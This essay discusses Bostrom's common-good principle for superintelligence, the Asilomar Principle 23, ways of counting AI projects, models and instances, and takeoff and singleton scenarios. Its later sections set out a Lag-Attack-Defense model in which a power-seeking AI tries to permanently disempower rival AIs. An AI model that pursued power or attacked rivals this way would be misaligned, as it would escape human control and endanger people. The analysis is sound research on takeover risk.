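# The common-good principle for superintelligence: one development effort or many AI systems

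## The principle, and four ways to count AI systems

The common-good principle is that developers should build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best human abilities across nearly all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the principle in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), and the Future of Life Institute's *AI principles* contain a close variant.

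Who this rule applies to depends on how many parties build advanced AI. If one company or government builds the first superintelligence and nobody else can catch up, the duty to share the gains falls on that builder alone. If thousands of firms and governments each own capable systems, no single party holds the whole benefit, and sharing it looks more like tax policy or trade law. People who write about AI disagree about which of these worlds is coming. Some of that disagreement is verbal, because "one" and "many" can refer to several things.

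### Why Bostrom wanted agreement early

*Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's guide to this part of the book, quotes the common-good principle from page 254. Bostrom sets two requirements there: the work must be meant to benefit every human being, and it must serve "widely shared ethical ideals". A project could meet one of these requirements and fail the other. For example, a company might pay everyone on Earth an equal dividend while running the world in a way that most of them find repugnant.

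Bostrom came to the principle through a worry about races. If several projects are close to superintelligence and the first to arrive takes most of the reward, each has a reason to put less effort into safety and more into speed. In his simple model, a team's performance is its capability minus a penalty for the precautions it takes. The reading guide corrects this model by noting that precautions must also benefit the team, since otherwise no team would take any, even without a rival. Winning carelessly may ruin the world and make the prize less valuable, so each team weighs a better chance of winning against a more valuable prize. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher whose comments appear in the guide, thought even this was probably too simple for real markets, where customers may reward a careful firm and safety work may improve the product.

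While nobody knows who will develop superintelligence first, every party might lose, so an early agreement to share the benefits protects them all. Once a leader emerges, that leader would have to give up something it expects to have. But when the outcome is most uncertain, few people take the matter seriously enough to negotiate. Bostrom therefore proposed starting with a voluntary norm that people and organisations could endorse while superintelligence was still remote, with laws and treaties to follow.

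His other reason is that people gain less from each additional unit of wealth. By itself, this affects how widely to share but doesn't affect the timing. The two reasons work together, however. Suppose, for example, that two rivals each start with 1 unit of wealth and have an even chance of winning a prize of 1,000, and that every doubling of wealth adds the same amount to a person's satisfaction.

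- If the winner takes everything, one rival ends with 1,001 units, which is about ten doublings, and the other gets none. The average is five.
- If they agree to split the prize, each ends with 501 units, which is about nine doublings.

Both should sign an agreement to share before the race. Once the race is over, the winner would give up one doubling by sharing and get nothing in return, so self-interest no longer supports it. But the loser would gain nine doublings, so a winner with even a little generosity might share anyway.

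The result depends on the assumption about doublings. If satisfaction rose in proportion to wealth, the gamble and the split would both be worth 501 units on average, and a rival who did not mind risk would have no reason to prefer either. The reading guide suggests this could happen if future wealth bought extra years of life, whereas today it buys entertainments that a rich person has no time to enjoy.

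Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, later offered an argument that does not depend on how much anyone wants money. *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a reader's summary of the paper under its earlier title, puts the argument in terms of fairness. Everyone bears the risk that superintelligence causes a catastrophe, whether or not they agreed to it, so everyone should have a share of the reward. This argument still applies after the race is over, because the winner owes something to the eight billion people it put in danger, even if they can no longer bargain for it.

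A winner might not share its gains. One commenter on the reading guide expected everybody to favour the principle until some party gained an advantage, and that party then to keep what it had. To prevent this, the commenter proposed entangling the rivals' work so early and so thoroughly that none could break away. The objection also applies to Bostrom's plan to establish a norm first and a treaty later, since the treaty has to be in place before any party takes the lead. On his website Bostrom now calls the birth of superintelligence "presumably not very far off" and says that people mostly failed to use the years since the book to prepare. If he is right about both, the time when agreement would have been easiest has largely passed.

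### Superintelligence, takeoff and the singleton

For Bostrom and his co-authors, machine superintelligence has to be general, so a chess program does not qualify, however well it plays. They also expect it to bring revolutionary advances across a very wide range of industries, much faster than technology progresses today. A stricter test compares the AI with a large organisation instead of a gifted individual, because a company or research institute can already do things that none of its members could do alone. A US executive order of September 2026 uses "Super Intelligence" far more loosely, for everything that federal law already calls artificial intelligence, as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

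*Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom's book calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts days or less. Brundage's *superintelligence review* reports that Bostrom did not rule out a slow takeoff but wanted readers to take the quicker kinds seriously. One mechanism for a quick takeoff is an "intelligence explosion", in which early superintelligent systems build better ones, which then do the same.

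Takeoff speed determines how much a lead matters. In a takeoff that lasts twenty years, a follower six months behind the leader reaches each stage at almost the same time, but in one that lasts a week, the leader finishes before the follower begins. A lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals is called a *decisive strategic advantage*. A holder need not use this advantage to dominate, and Bostrom and colleagues list a reason to want somebody to have it. If the world were failing to coordinate against some catastrophe, such as a cheap doomsday weapon, the holder could step in and stabilise the situation. They do not explain in that passage why the holder would then step back.

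A future is *unipolar* if one dominant power shapes it, and *multipolar* if several powers have to take one another into account. The strongest kind of unipolar outcome is a *singleton*. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it has effective control over the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory.

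Under this definition, a singleton need not be an AI. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a friendly superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to thwart. Another is a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favour one another, provided it coordinates behaviour across the whole world. A singleton also need not come from a single project. Cultures could converge on the same values, or governments could build up a world authority after a disaster, much as they created the League of Nations and the United Nations after the two world wars. A singleton can contain a wide variety of agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A world with a billion separately owned AI systems would still be a singleton if one elected body could reliably overrule all the owners.

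The number of projects before takeoff is a poor guide to the number of powers after it. A crowded and hostile race can end with one winner who runs everything. In his 2014 book, Bostrom also raises the possibility that states could pool their efforts in one joint project and keep it from becoming a singleton.

A singleton could serve the common-good principle or violate it. Bostrom thinks a good one could stop arms races and prevent a small group from seizing most of the world's resources. He also thinks a singleton set up in advance could divide the benefits more evenly than one that grew out of somebody's technological lead. A bad singleton would be worse than a bad state, because people could not leave it, no other state could overtake it or intervene, and reformers would have no better examples abroad to point to. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth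 would eventually form a singleton, but he gave no date, and that view doesn't settle who would build the first superintelligence.

### One or many of what?

Someone who asks whether there will be one superintelligence or many may be counting projects, distinct models, running instances, or the people and bodies in control. A *project* is one organisation, or several under one command, developing frontier AI. An *instance* is one running copy of a model.

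Suppose a single company has all of the world's most advanced AI. It has trained three models and runs ten thousand instances of them, and a million customers send those instances work.

| What to count | Number | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 1 | How many parties a rule about development has to reach |
| Distinct models | 3 | How many different sets of strengths and faults are in use |
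| Running instances | 10,000 | How much work can go on at once |
| People or bodies in control | 1 or 1,000,000 | Who decides what the work is for |

This world has one AI effort by the first count, and a government that wanted to impose the common-good principle would need to deal with one firm. By the third count, it has many AI systems. Both descriptions are accurate, so two people could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether this world is "centralised".

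The number of instances is the easiest count to read too much into. Ten thousand running copies of three models protect against error only about as well as three systems would, because a fault in one model is present in every copy of it at the same time. Copies of the same model can still work against each other. For example, two customers on opposite sides of a lawsuit might each use the same model for their own case, and sharing a model doesn't determine who wins.

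Control is harder to count, so the table gives two numbers for it. On an ordinary day, the million customers choose the tasks, while the company sets the prices, limits what the models will do, and decides who may have an account. The company can also withdraw a model overnight, and a government may be able to give the company orders. So control can look dispersed for years before an emergency reveals that one body held it all along.

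The counts can also change independently. If the company published the trained parameters of one model, so that anyone could download and run it, the world would still have one project and three models. But nobody could say how many instances were running, and the company could no longer switch them all off. If instead a second company caught up, and both answered to the same ministry, the number of projects would double while final control stayed in one place.

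Bostrom's wording concerns how people *develop* superintelligence, so projects are the natural thing to count. But who benefits depends heavily on who controls it and on what terms others can use it. A sole developer could train its models with all humanity in mind and then sell them at a price most people can't afford. It is unclear from Bostrom's sentence alone whether that would break the principle.

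Brundage made a related complaint about the original chapter. He argued that "AI" is too coarse a unit for deciding how much collaboration the world needs, since the answer depends on what people are building. He pointed out that a highly secretive international project makes less sense if progress is slow and incremental. The choice between binding one developer and writing rules for a market of thousands also depends on what people are building.

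Applying the principle raises three questions. Is advanced AI heading toward one dominant effort or toward many systems under many owners, and by which way of counting? What would either outcome mean for sharing the benefits with people who control no advanced AI? And how far can anyone trust a forecast of where AI development will end, given that the answers to the first two questions rest on claims about a technology that does not yet exist?

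## The Asilomar vote of 2017: what the principle asks, and of whom

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, held a conference at Asilomar in California to find out whether people in AI shared a vision for the field. The attendees settled on 23 principles, the last of which restates Bostrom's common-good principle in slightly different words.

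According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers started from published reports on AI and a long list of opinions about how to manage it. They looked for overlaps, condensed the list into draft principles, surveyed the people who planned to attend and revised the draft considerably in response. At the conference, small groups improved some principles, added several new ones and wrote competing versions of others. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on every version. Each principle on the final list had the support of at least 90% of them.

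Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said in Conn's *Bart Selman Interview* (2017) that most of the principles had simply sounded good when people discussed them over lunch. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, recalled in the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview* that he was "a little bit torn" about signing, because he disliked the wording of many principles, though he thought the spirit was right. The voting rule allowed for many such reservations, because a different tenth of the participants could reject each principle without defeating it. Every participant could have voted against two of the 23 principles, and the whole list would still have passed.

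A sentence is also more likely to pass a 90% rule if people can read it in different ways. John C. Havens, who ran an ethics initiative at the engineering association IEEE, warned in Conn's *John C. Havens Interview* (2017) that the more universal a principle is, the less specific and practical it may become. The vote therefore shows that nearly everyone accepted the sentence, but not what they thought it required. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy mentioned in Conn's *Roman Yampolskiy Interview* (2017) that the conference ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The Future of Life Institute published fifteen interviews about the principles, which are better evidence of what people meant.

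### "Rather than one state or organization"

Principle 23 of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) keeps Bostrom's requirement that superintelligence serve "widely shared ethical ideals". It also requires that developers build superintelligence "for the benefit of all humanity rather than one state or organization", a contrast absent from Bostrom's version.

The phrase "rather than one state or organization" is strictly redundant, since whatever benefits all humanity can't benefit only one state. But it reflects a particular fear, that a single government or company will get superintelligence first and keep the gains. Suppose instead that twelve companies in three countries build it, and their customers and shareholders take nearly all the gains. This would break the principle, because most of humanity would get little. Yet defenders of the arrangement could truthfully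 say that no one state or organisation had captured the benefit.

The added words restrict who may benefit from superintelligence but not who may build it. One state could develop it alone and comply, provided everybody gained from it, while a hundred states developing it together would violate the principle if they shut out the rest.

Two other Asilomar principles fit a world of many systems better. Under Principle 14, AI technologies should benefit "as many people as possible", and under Principle 15, the prosperity they create should be shared broadly. Both apply to ordinary AI as well as to superintelligence. In the Future of Life Institute's *Susan Craw Interview*, Susan Craw, an AI researcher at Robert Gordon University, stressed the plural "technologies". In her view, a particular technology need not help everyone as long as the technologies together help people. That test is reasonable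 for a market with thousands of products, but not if there is only one superintelligence, because no other product can help the people it leaves out.

### Whose ideals, and in which machine?

Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher who studies moral judgment, thought the common-good principle was fairly straightforward. In Conn's *Joshua Greene Interview* (2017), he said he most valued announcing it before anyone had "a very strong, selfish interest in flouting it", a point he credited to Bostrom. He added that advanced AI is part of humanity's common endowment, like clean air and water, and that "It's not yours" is the principles' message to whoever gets it first.

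This goes further than Bostrom's bargain, in which rivals agree to divide a prize that each hopes to win. If Greene is right, the winner never had a claim to the whole prize. His comparison with clean air is awkward because nobody made the atmosphere, whereas a company pays for its chips and engineers. His comparison with basic healthcare works better, because doctors and nurses produce healthcare and many people still believe that everyone has a moral claim to it. But societies that accept this claim also pay the doctors, so the comparison doesn't settle how much a builder of superintelligence could fairly keep.

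The phrase "widely shared ethical ideals" drew the most doubt. In Conn's *Patrick Lin Interview* (2017), Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, called Principle 23 perhaps the most ambitious of all. If people have no common set of values, he said, somebody must judge whose ethics to follow, and everyone will propose their own. Yampolskiy added that even the values people agree on change over time. Havens suggested starting from established human rights, because the United Nations has already written them down and people can point to the text whether or not they agree with it.

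Susan Schneider, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, explained in Conn's *Susan Schneider Interview* (2017) why this is difficult. People readily agree on vague ideals, but they agree less as the ideals become more specific. Almost everyone accepts a rule against harming humans, for example. But sometimes every available action harms somebody, and choosing among them requires an ethical theory. A utilitarian would sacrifice one person for the greater good, while a follower of Kant would refuse, at least without that person's consent. Even if philosophers settled the matter, engineers would still have to specify the answer in a machine and ensure that the machine followed it.

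Schneider also doubted that the different businesses building such systems would all code in the same ideals. She suggested they might not need to, as long as consumers know which ideals a system follows. This would turn the principle into something like a labelling rule, which suits a world of many systems, where a person who dislikes one product can choose another. But it would do little for a bystander harmed by somebody else's system. With a single superintelligence there would be no other product to choose, so its builder would have to settle the disagreement over ideals for everyone.

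Some of the people involved doubted that there would be just one superintelligence. Craw thought that developing superintelligence would take a lot of collaboration and sharing. She hoped that in an arms race, well-behaved countries and organisations would keep up with a rogue state because there are more of them and they can share more. Weld expected AI to exceed people at many specific tasks long before any machine did so in general. He said these narrower systems could then be "a significant counterbalance" to a general one, and pointed to Oren Etzioni's proposal for "AI guardians" that would monitor other AI systems.

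Elon Musk, who signed the principles, had described a similar hope in an interview about OpenAI with his co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. Elektor's *OpenAI* reported that Altman wanted AI "made freely available to everyone" rather than a single entity vastly more powerful than any human. It also quoted Musk, who wanted AI to be an extension of each person, as email and phone apps are, and not "a large central intelligence". In this view, distributing AI widely is how its benefit is shared. But Elektor wrote that distributed superintelligence would benefit everyone *with access*, an important condition because it leaves out people without access, whom Principle 23 was supposed to protect.

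### Three readings of the duty

Principle 23 does not specify who, if anyone, must act. It could be a duty on each developer, a duty on governments, or a standard for judging outcomes.

The word "developed" favours the first of these. If there is one project, everyone knows who the developer is and can ask what it has done for the people it might leave out. Suppose instead that fifty firms each sell a capable system for $20 a month, and each sincerely intends to help humanity, but two billion people, a quarter of the world, can't afford any of the fifty. No firm has kept its system for one state or organisation, and it would be strange to tell each of them that it must personally serve all two billion, so every firm can make a decent case that it complied.

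Weld had noticed a similar problem in Principle 18, which opposes an arms race in autonomous weapons. It takes two to race, he said, and each side will claim that it would stop if the other relaxed. He asked what force a principle can have when it takes several parties to violate it and each can blame another, an objection that also applies to the fifty firms.

A government can address such a joint failure by taxing all the firms in its territory or requiring them to serve people who can't pay. But the principle mentions states only as possible hoarders. Havens imagined reading it as a government official and asking, "what do I do?" He said New Jersey, the United States and Israel would each still put their own needs first. Even a conscientious government mostly taxes and protects its own residents, so this reading is weakest for people in countries with no AI firms, who would depend on foreign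 generosity or a treaty.

Legislators have quoted the principle more readily than they have acted on it. The California Legislature's *CA ACR96*, a resolution introduced in the 2023–2024 session, quotes Principle 23 in a "whereas" clause, which gives background and orders nothing. Treaties are slow to negotiate. In 2017 Lin was encouraged that the United Nations had just agreed to hold meetings on whether to regulate "killer robots". The Future of Life Institute reported that in September 2026 ministers and UN officials were still calling on states to *begin* negotiating a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. If superintelligence is at all close, a treaty that moved at this pace could arrive too late to constrain its builders.

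The third reading avoids the question of blame. Havens proposed choosing about ten measures of well-being, from sources such as the OECD's Better Life Index, and checking whether they rise. This test works for one project or fifty thousand. But an average can rise while a billion people get poorer, and "all humanity" surely rules that out. A better test would measure outcomes for the people who gain least. It still wouldn't make anyone responsible for fixing the problems it found, so some government or developer would also have to accept that duty.

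Lin thought that norms and principles were "much better than nothing" but that people would be in for "a rough ride" if norms were the main defence. That seems right for all three readings, especially the first, since a developer willing to ignore the principle is also the most likely to hoard the benefits.

### How much, and for whom

The word "benefit" is vague enough that a builder could meet the principle with a token gift. Bostrom and colleagues partly fixed this with two criteria. *Universal benefit* means that everyone alive at the transition to superintelligence, and anyone else it could harm, gets some share of the gains. *Epsilon-magnanimity*, named after the letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity, means that people set aside resources to satisfy a value once a minute fraction of the world's total would be enough and hardly anyone objects for reasons other than the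 expense. A guaranteed income for every person would qualify, and animal welfare or a community's artistic projects might too.

Their argument for universal benefit is that everyone who bears the risk should, in fairness, share the reward. Their example is a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. They generalise the argument into a "Risk Compensation Principle", under which policymakers should consider compensating people for the risks that others impose on them, even if the harm never comes. The case for this is strongest where full compensation would be impossible afterwards, for instance because the victims would be dead. They also caution that charging innovators for the risks they create, without crediting them for the benefits they spread, may discourage useful experiments.

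This argument offers a way to handle the fifty firms. If a developer's obligation depends on the danger it adds, the firms can divide the total obligation among themselves, and none has to serve the whole world alone. But each firm's share is hard to measure, because how recklessly a firm behaves depends on how much pressure its rivals put on it.

The two criteria also leave the size of the payment open. The argument from risk is that people should get a "commensurate portion" of the benefits, but the criterion itself requires only some share. A dollar a year for each person would meet the criterion, but few people would think it fair compensation for even a small chance of being killed.

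Bostrom and colleagues illustrate magnanimity with an economy so large that 5% of its output would pay everyone on Earth $40,000 a year. For 7.6 billion people, this requires world output of about $6 quadrillion, which is 50 to 75 times the 2017 level, or roughly six doublings. They argue that in such a world, giving a little rather than nothing matters more than giving a lot rather than a little, so the aim should be to make giving nothing as unlikely as possible.

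A footnote applies this to the question of one power or many. The world could be magnanimous because many actors with different values each have some influence, or because one extremely powerful actor happens to be magnanimous. The paper does not compare the two routes, but a rough calculation shows the trade-off.

- If a single winner has a 90% chance of being generous, there is a 10% chance that everyone else gets nothing.
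- If ten equal powers each have only a 50% chance, and they decide independently, the chance that all ten refuse is about one in a thousand.

The ten powers look much safer on this count because there are more chances that one of them will be generous, but a single donor may not give enough. Each power has a tenth of the world's income, so a programme that costs 5% of world output would take half of the donor's income. That is no longer a minute fraction, and the donor may well decline. The world economy would have to grow another tenfold before the programme cost only 5% of the donor's income. The assumption of independence is also shaky, because powers in close competition might all cut their giving at the same time for fear of falling behind. The powers may therefore need to act together to make the gift large enough.

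People would want to keep more than their income. Bostrom and colleagues point out that most people would much rather be certain of controlling one life, their own, than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. They conclude that a good arrangement would spread power as well as wealth, at least far enough for people to run their own lives. A sole developer that gave everyone a generous income but decided everything else itself would not meet this standard.

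### From a stated purpose to a prohibition

The Institute's demands have since become stricter. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In autumn 2025 it published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

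The 2017 principle set a condition on the purpose of development, so a builder with the right aims could go ahead, subject to the safety measures in the rest of the list. Under the 2025 statement, even a company that had promised all its profits to the world's poor would have to wait until scientists were satisfied and the public had agreed. The statement doesn't mention shared ideals or shared benefits, so taken literally, it would allow a single firm to build superintelligence and keep the profits once those two conditions were met.

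The need for public agreement might make the benefits matter again, since voters may refuse to accept a danger from which they gain nothing. Bostrom and colleagues would compensate the girl in Azerbaijan for a risk she never accepted, whereas the statement would require the public to accept the risk first. But the statement does not define "the public". If a majority in the country where the developer is based were enough, her opinion would not count. The statement also names no body to decide when scientists have reached a consensus.

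Under a prohibition, each of the fifty firms would be at fault if it continued to build, whatever the others did. But a prohibition is much harder to impose on fifty firms than on one, and a single holdout could defeat it. Schneider said in 2017 that a global ban on AI, or even on artificial general intelligence, was "not practical at this point", and that the problem with any rule would be renegade countries and groups. The 2025 statement does not explain how to deal with them. In practice governments would have to do so, so the statement is closest to the second reading of Principle 23.

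The Future of Life Institute lists 106,385 signatories to the statement and 5,720 to the Asilomar principles. The statement is a petition with no legal force. In February 2026, during a dispute over an ultimatum from the US Department of War, the Institute's president, Max Tegmark, argued that safety must not be "at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and called on lawmakers to put red lines into law.

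## The argument for a single winner, and a model that tests it

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that the first project to build superintelligence could pull so far ahead that nobody else could stop it. AI that improves AI would make takeoff fast, which would turn a small lead into a decisive strategic advantage. If he was right, the common-good principle has to bind the leading project before it gains that advantage.

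### How a six-month lead could become decisive

Bostrom expressed the speed at which an AI improves as a ratio:

speed of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

*Optimisation power* is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. *Recalcitrance* is how much effort each further gain takes. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. As the AI gets better at research, it supplies more, until it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else combined. Bostrom called this point the crossover. After it, every gain in ability adds to the effort behind the next gain.

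This feedback doesn't guarantee an explosion, because recalcitrance may rise too. Suppose that after the crossover, effort is proportional to the AI's capability, and that the first doubling of capability takes eight months.

- If recalcitrance stays the same, every later doubling also takes eight months.
- If recalcitrance doubles each time capability does, the next doublings take 16 months and then 32.
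- If recalcitrance halves each time, the next doublings take four months, then two, then one. On paper, infinitely many of them fit into 16 months.

In practice a shortage of chips or electricity would end the explosive case, though perhaps only after the AI had far surpassed people. Bostrom gave some reasons to expect low recalcitrance near the human level. For example, a system might lack just one crucial insight, or the world might already have much more computing power than the system needs, so that it could expand as soon as the software worked.

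The argument's next step is that a fast takeoff could make one project dominant. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote Bostrom's example of a takeoff that lasts one year. A project needs nine months to get from the human level to the crossover and another three to reach strong superintelligence, and the leader starts six months before its nearest rival. The leader therefore finishes in month 12, while the rival doesn't reach the crossover until month 15. The lead is still six months when the leader finishes, but the leader now has a superintelligence and the rival has a system that still depends mostly on human researchers.

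### Hanson's reply, and Brundage's

The economist Robin Hanson had already disputed this kind of argument in 2008, when he debated the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI rewriting its own code might leave the rest of the world behind, and compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction. Hanson replied that rivals copy innovations, employees take them to new jobs, and inventors often earn more by selling an improvement than by keeping it to themselves. He argued that growth therefore tends to spread through an economy instead of concentrating in one firm.

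Hanson asked readers to imagine a company, UberTool, whose tools made it better at making tools, and to consider whether it would really take over the world. He offered Douglas Engelbart as a real-life candidate. In the 1960s, Engelbart's laboratory developed the computer mouse as part of a plan to help people improve their own tools. His ideas spread, and other people made fortunes from them. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had not changed the researchers' brains, whereas an AI would improve the part that does the thinking.

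Leaks give less protection the faster the leader grows. Suppose a follower copies everything the leader does, two months late. If capability doubles every year, the leader is never more than about 12% ahead. If it doubles every week, the leader is about 400 times as capable as the follower. Hanson's reply is therefore convincing for growth at anything like today's pace, but it isn't enough by itself to refute someone who expects weekly doublings.

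Trade protects rivals in another way. A leader that buys chips, electricity and data has to pay for them, so its suppliers grow richer too. This protection lasts only while the leader is too weak to take what it needs without paying.

Brundage objected that many of Bostrom's proposals depend on recalcitrance being low. In *Superintelligence 28* he granted that it might be, but said this wasn't obvious and that people should also work out which proposals would suit other levels. One commenter disagreed, arguing that if recalcitrance is high, the world has more time and needs less help, so effort should go to the dangerous case, where it is low. This is a reasonable way to choose a research topic, but it doesn't show that the dangerous case is likely. It also works only if preparing for a fast takeoff does no harm in a slow one, and a secretive world project might well do harm if AI took forty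 years to arrive.

### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a model to work out when the leader would win. In it, the first general, strategic and power-seeking AI aims to disable any rival that could later obstruct its plans, and the second aims to protect itself in time. An *attack* is any action that permanently disempowers a rival that has not completed a defence. The model does not specify what an attack or a defence would consist of, and uses only how long each would take.

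They also define takeoff differently from Bostrom. It begins when an AI comes into existence and ends once the AI is pursuing its goals autonomously and is able to attack or defend. The model has four durations:

- **Takeoff time** is how long this process lasts.
- **Lag time** is the gap between the start of the first AI's takeoff and the start of the second's.
- **Attack time** is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
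- **Defence time** is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defence.

Counting from the start of the first AI's takeoff, its attack comes after takeoff time plus attack time. The second AI is safe after lag time plus takeoff time plus defence time. There is one winner if the attack comes first:

takeoff + attack < lag + takeoff + defence

Takeoff time is on both sides, so it cancels:

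attack < lag + defence

For example, suppose an attack takes 30 days, a defence takes 10 and the lag is 15. Not counting takeoff, the defence is ready on day 25, five days before the attack, and both AIs survive. With a lag of 25 days, the defence isn't ready until day 35 and the leader wins. Neither result depends on whether takeoff lasts a week or ten years.

This seems to contradict Bostrom, who treated the speed and shape of takeoff as central. The difference arises because the model assumes that a finished defence always holds, however capable the attacker has become. In Bostrom's example, the leader wins because it is vastly more capable by the time it acts, which the model does not allow for. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that takeoff would matter again if the chance of a successful attack depended on the two AIs' relative capability.

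Takeoff time also cancels out only if both AIs take equally long, and the leaks Hanson describes would probably let the follower go faster. If copying cuts the follower's takeoff by 20%, it saves 20 days in a 100-day takeoff but only two in a ten-day one. A slow takeoff would then help the follower, much as Hanson and Bostrom would expect.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use an example about limiting the AIs' resources to show another way speed can matter. Suppose that attack takes 100 days, defence 50 and lag 51. The leader wins by one day, because lag and defence together take 101 days. If scarcer resources make attack and defence each take 50% longer, the attack needs 150 days while lag and defence add up to only 126, so both AIs survive. Conversely, anything that speeds up both AIs equally but leaves the lag unchanged favours the leader. If a fast takeoff produced AIs that could plan in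 hours instead of weeks, it would favour a single winner, even though the takeoff's own duration cancels out of the comparison.

### Putting probabilities on the outcome

Nobody knows these durations, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer two ways to work with the uncertainty. The rougher way requires only probabilities for how the three durations rank in length. The leader is certain to win if either defence or the lag alone takes longer than attack.

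They imagine someone who expects a lag of months, with attack and defence each taking days and defence taking about half as long as attack. That person might assign these probabilities:

| Order, longest first | Probability | One winner? |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Yes |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Yes |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Yes |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Yes |
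| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Possibly |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Possibly |

The probabilities of the four cases in which the leader is certain to win add up to 0.92. This is a lower bound because the leader may also win when attack takes longer than either the lag or defence. For example, if attack took ten days, the lag was six days and defence took five, the lag and defence together would still exceed the attack time by a day. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein chose the beliefs behind the 0.92 for illustration, so it is not an estimate of how likely a single winner is. Nearly all of it comes from the belief that the lag is much longer than an attack.

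They do argue provisionally, based on computer security research, that attacks would be quicker than defences. Suppose a system has a hundred flaws, and attacker and defender each have the resources to find one. The attacker succeeds unless both find the same flaw. But a defender with enough resources to find and repair nearly all hundred has the advantage. Which side has the advantage therefore depends on how much work people have put into defence before any conflict begins.

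The other way is to give each duration a probability distribution. Suppose that attack, defence and lag are independent and normally distributed, with means of 30, 10 and 15 days and standard deviations of 3 days each. The leader's margin is lag plus defence minus attack, so its mean is 15 + 10 − 30 = −5 days. The variances add, so the standard deviation of the margin is √(9 + 9 + 9), or about 5.2 days. The leader wins if the margin is above zero. Zero is about 0.96 standard deviations above the mean, so the leader has about a 17% chance of winning.

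If the average lag is 25 days instead of 15, the average margin becomes +5 days and the chance of a single winner rises to about 83%, so ten extra days turn a probable draw into a probable victory. This sensitivity comes partly from assuming that people know the durations to within a few days. With standard deviations of 6 days, the chance of a single winner is about 32% for the 15-day lag and 68% for the 25-day lag, and both move towards 50% as uncertainty grows. Real uncertainty about attack time could easily span weeks or years, so the model is better for identifying which factors matter than for forecasting.

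### Relaxing the assumptions

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein list eight assumptions behind the simple model. They work through the first four in detail and discuss the others more briefly.

| Assumption | What changes without it |
|---|---|
| Fixed roles: only the leader can attack and only the follower can defend | Little. The leader still prefers to attack, and the follower rarely dares to |
| Automatic behaviour: each AI attacks or defends as soon as it can | The leader may hold back if a failed attack would cost it enough |
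| Known positions: each AI knows whether it is ahead | An AI unsure of its position has more reason to defend |
| Two AIs | With more AIs, a single winner has to defeat all the others |
| Certain outcomes: an attack fails if the defence is complete and succeeds otherwise | Relative capability matters, and so does the shape of takeoff |
| A single round of conflict | Left for later work |
| Private decisions: neither AI knows what the other has chosen | The leader has to consider whether its attack would prompt a defence |
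| No bargaining | If trade is valuable enough for agreements to hold, several powers are more likely |

People might have the most influence over the second row. Suppose the leader values victory at 100, peaceful coexistence at 60 and a failed attack at 20. If *p* is its chance of winning, an attack is worth 20 + 80*p* on average, which is more than coexistence when *p* is above 50%. A leader with an 83% chance would attack. If trade with the follower raised the value of coexistence to 90, the leader would need a chance above 87.5%, so 83% would no longer be enough. But if a failed attack left the leader no worse off than coexistence, any chance of winning would justify an attack.

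The follower's choice is easier. If it is attacked, a failed defence is about as bad for it as no defence, so it has little to lose by trying. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect it to defend in nearly every case.

Adding AIs makes it harder for one to defeat all the others. If the leader had an 83% chance against each of five rivals, and the contests were independent, its chance of defeating all five would be about 40%. It would also have to divide its resources among the attacks, which would make each one slower. But the contests would not really be independent, since one powerful method might work against every rival. The rivals furthest behind would also be easier to beat.

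The assumption about bargaining is more debatable. Conflict harms both sides, so two rational parties should usually prefer a deal that reflects their relative strength. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw on the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that such deals fail when each side can lie about its strength or can't be trusted to keep its word. They think both problems would arise between AIs. The leader could still gain by attacking later, whatever the follower conceded.

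All eight assumptions also concern unified agents that seek power. Eric Drexler expects superintelligence to consist of many systems working together, so he would reject this starting point.

### Would many powers be safer?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that people would be safer with many powerful AIs than with one. Suppose each new AI has a 10% chance of being *aligned*, meaning its values match humanity's. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a friendly ruler. But if a large population of AIs survives, about 10% of them will be on humanity's side. The unaligned ones might also cooperate with people, as large states sometimes do with small states in their coalition.

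The argument depends on the number of AIs being large. If each AI independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, there is a 59% chance that none of five is aligned. With ten the chance is 35%, and it takes about fifty to bring it below 1%. A world with five surviving superintelligences would be multipolar, but probably none of them would be aligned with humanity.

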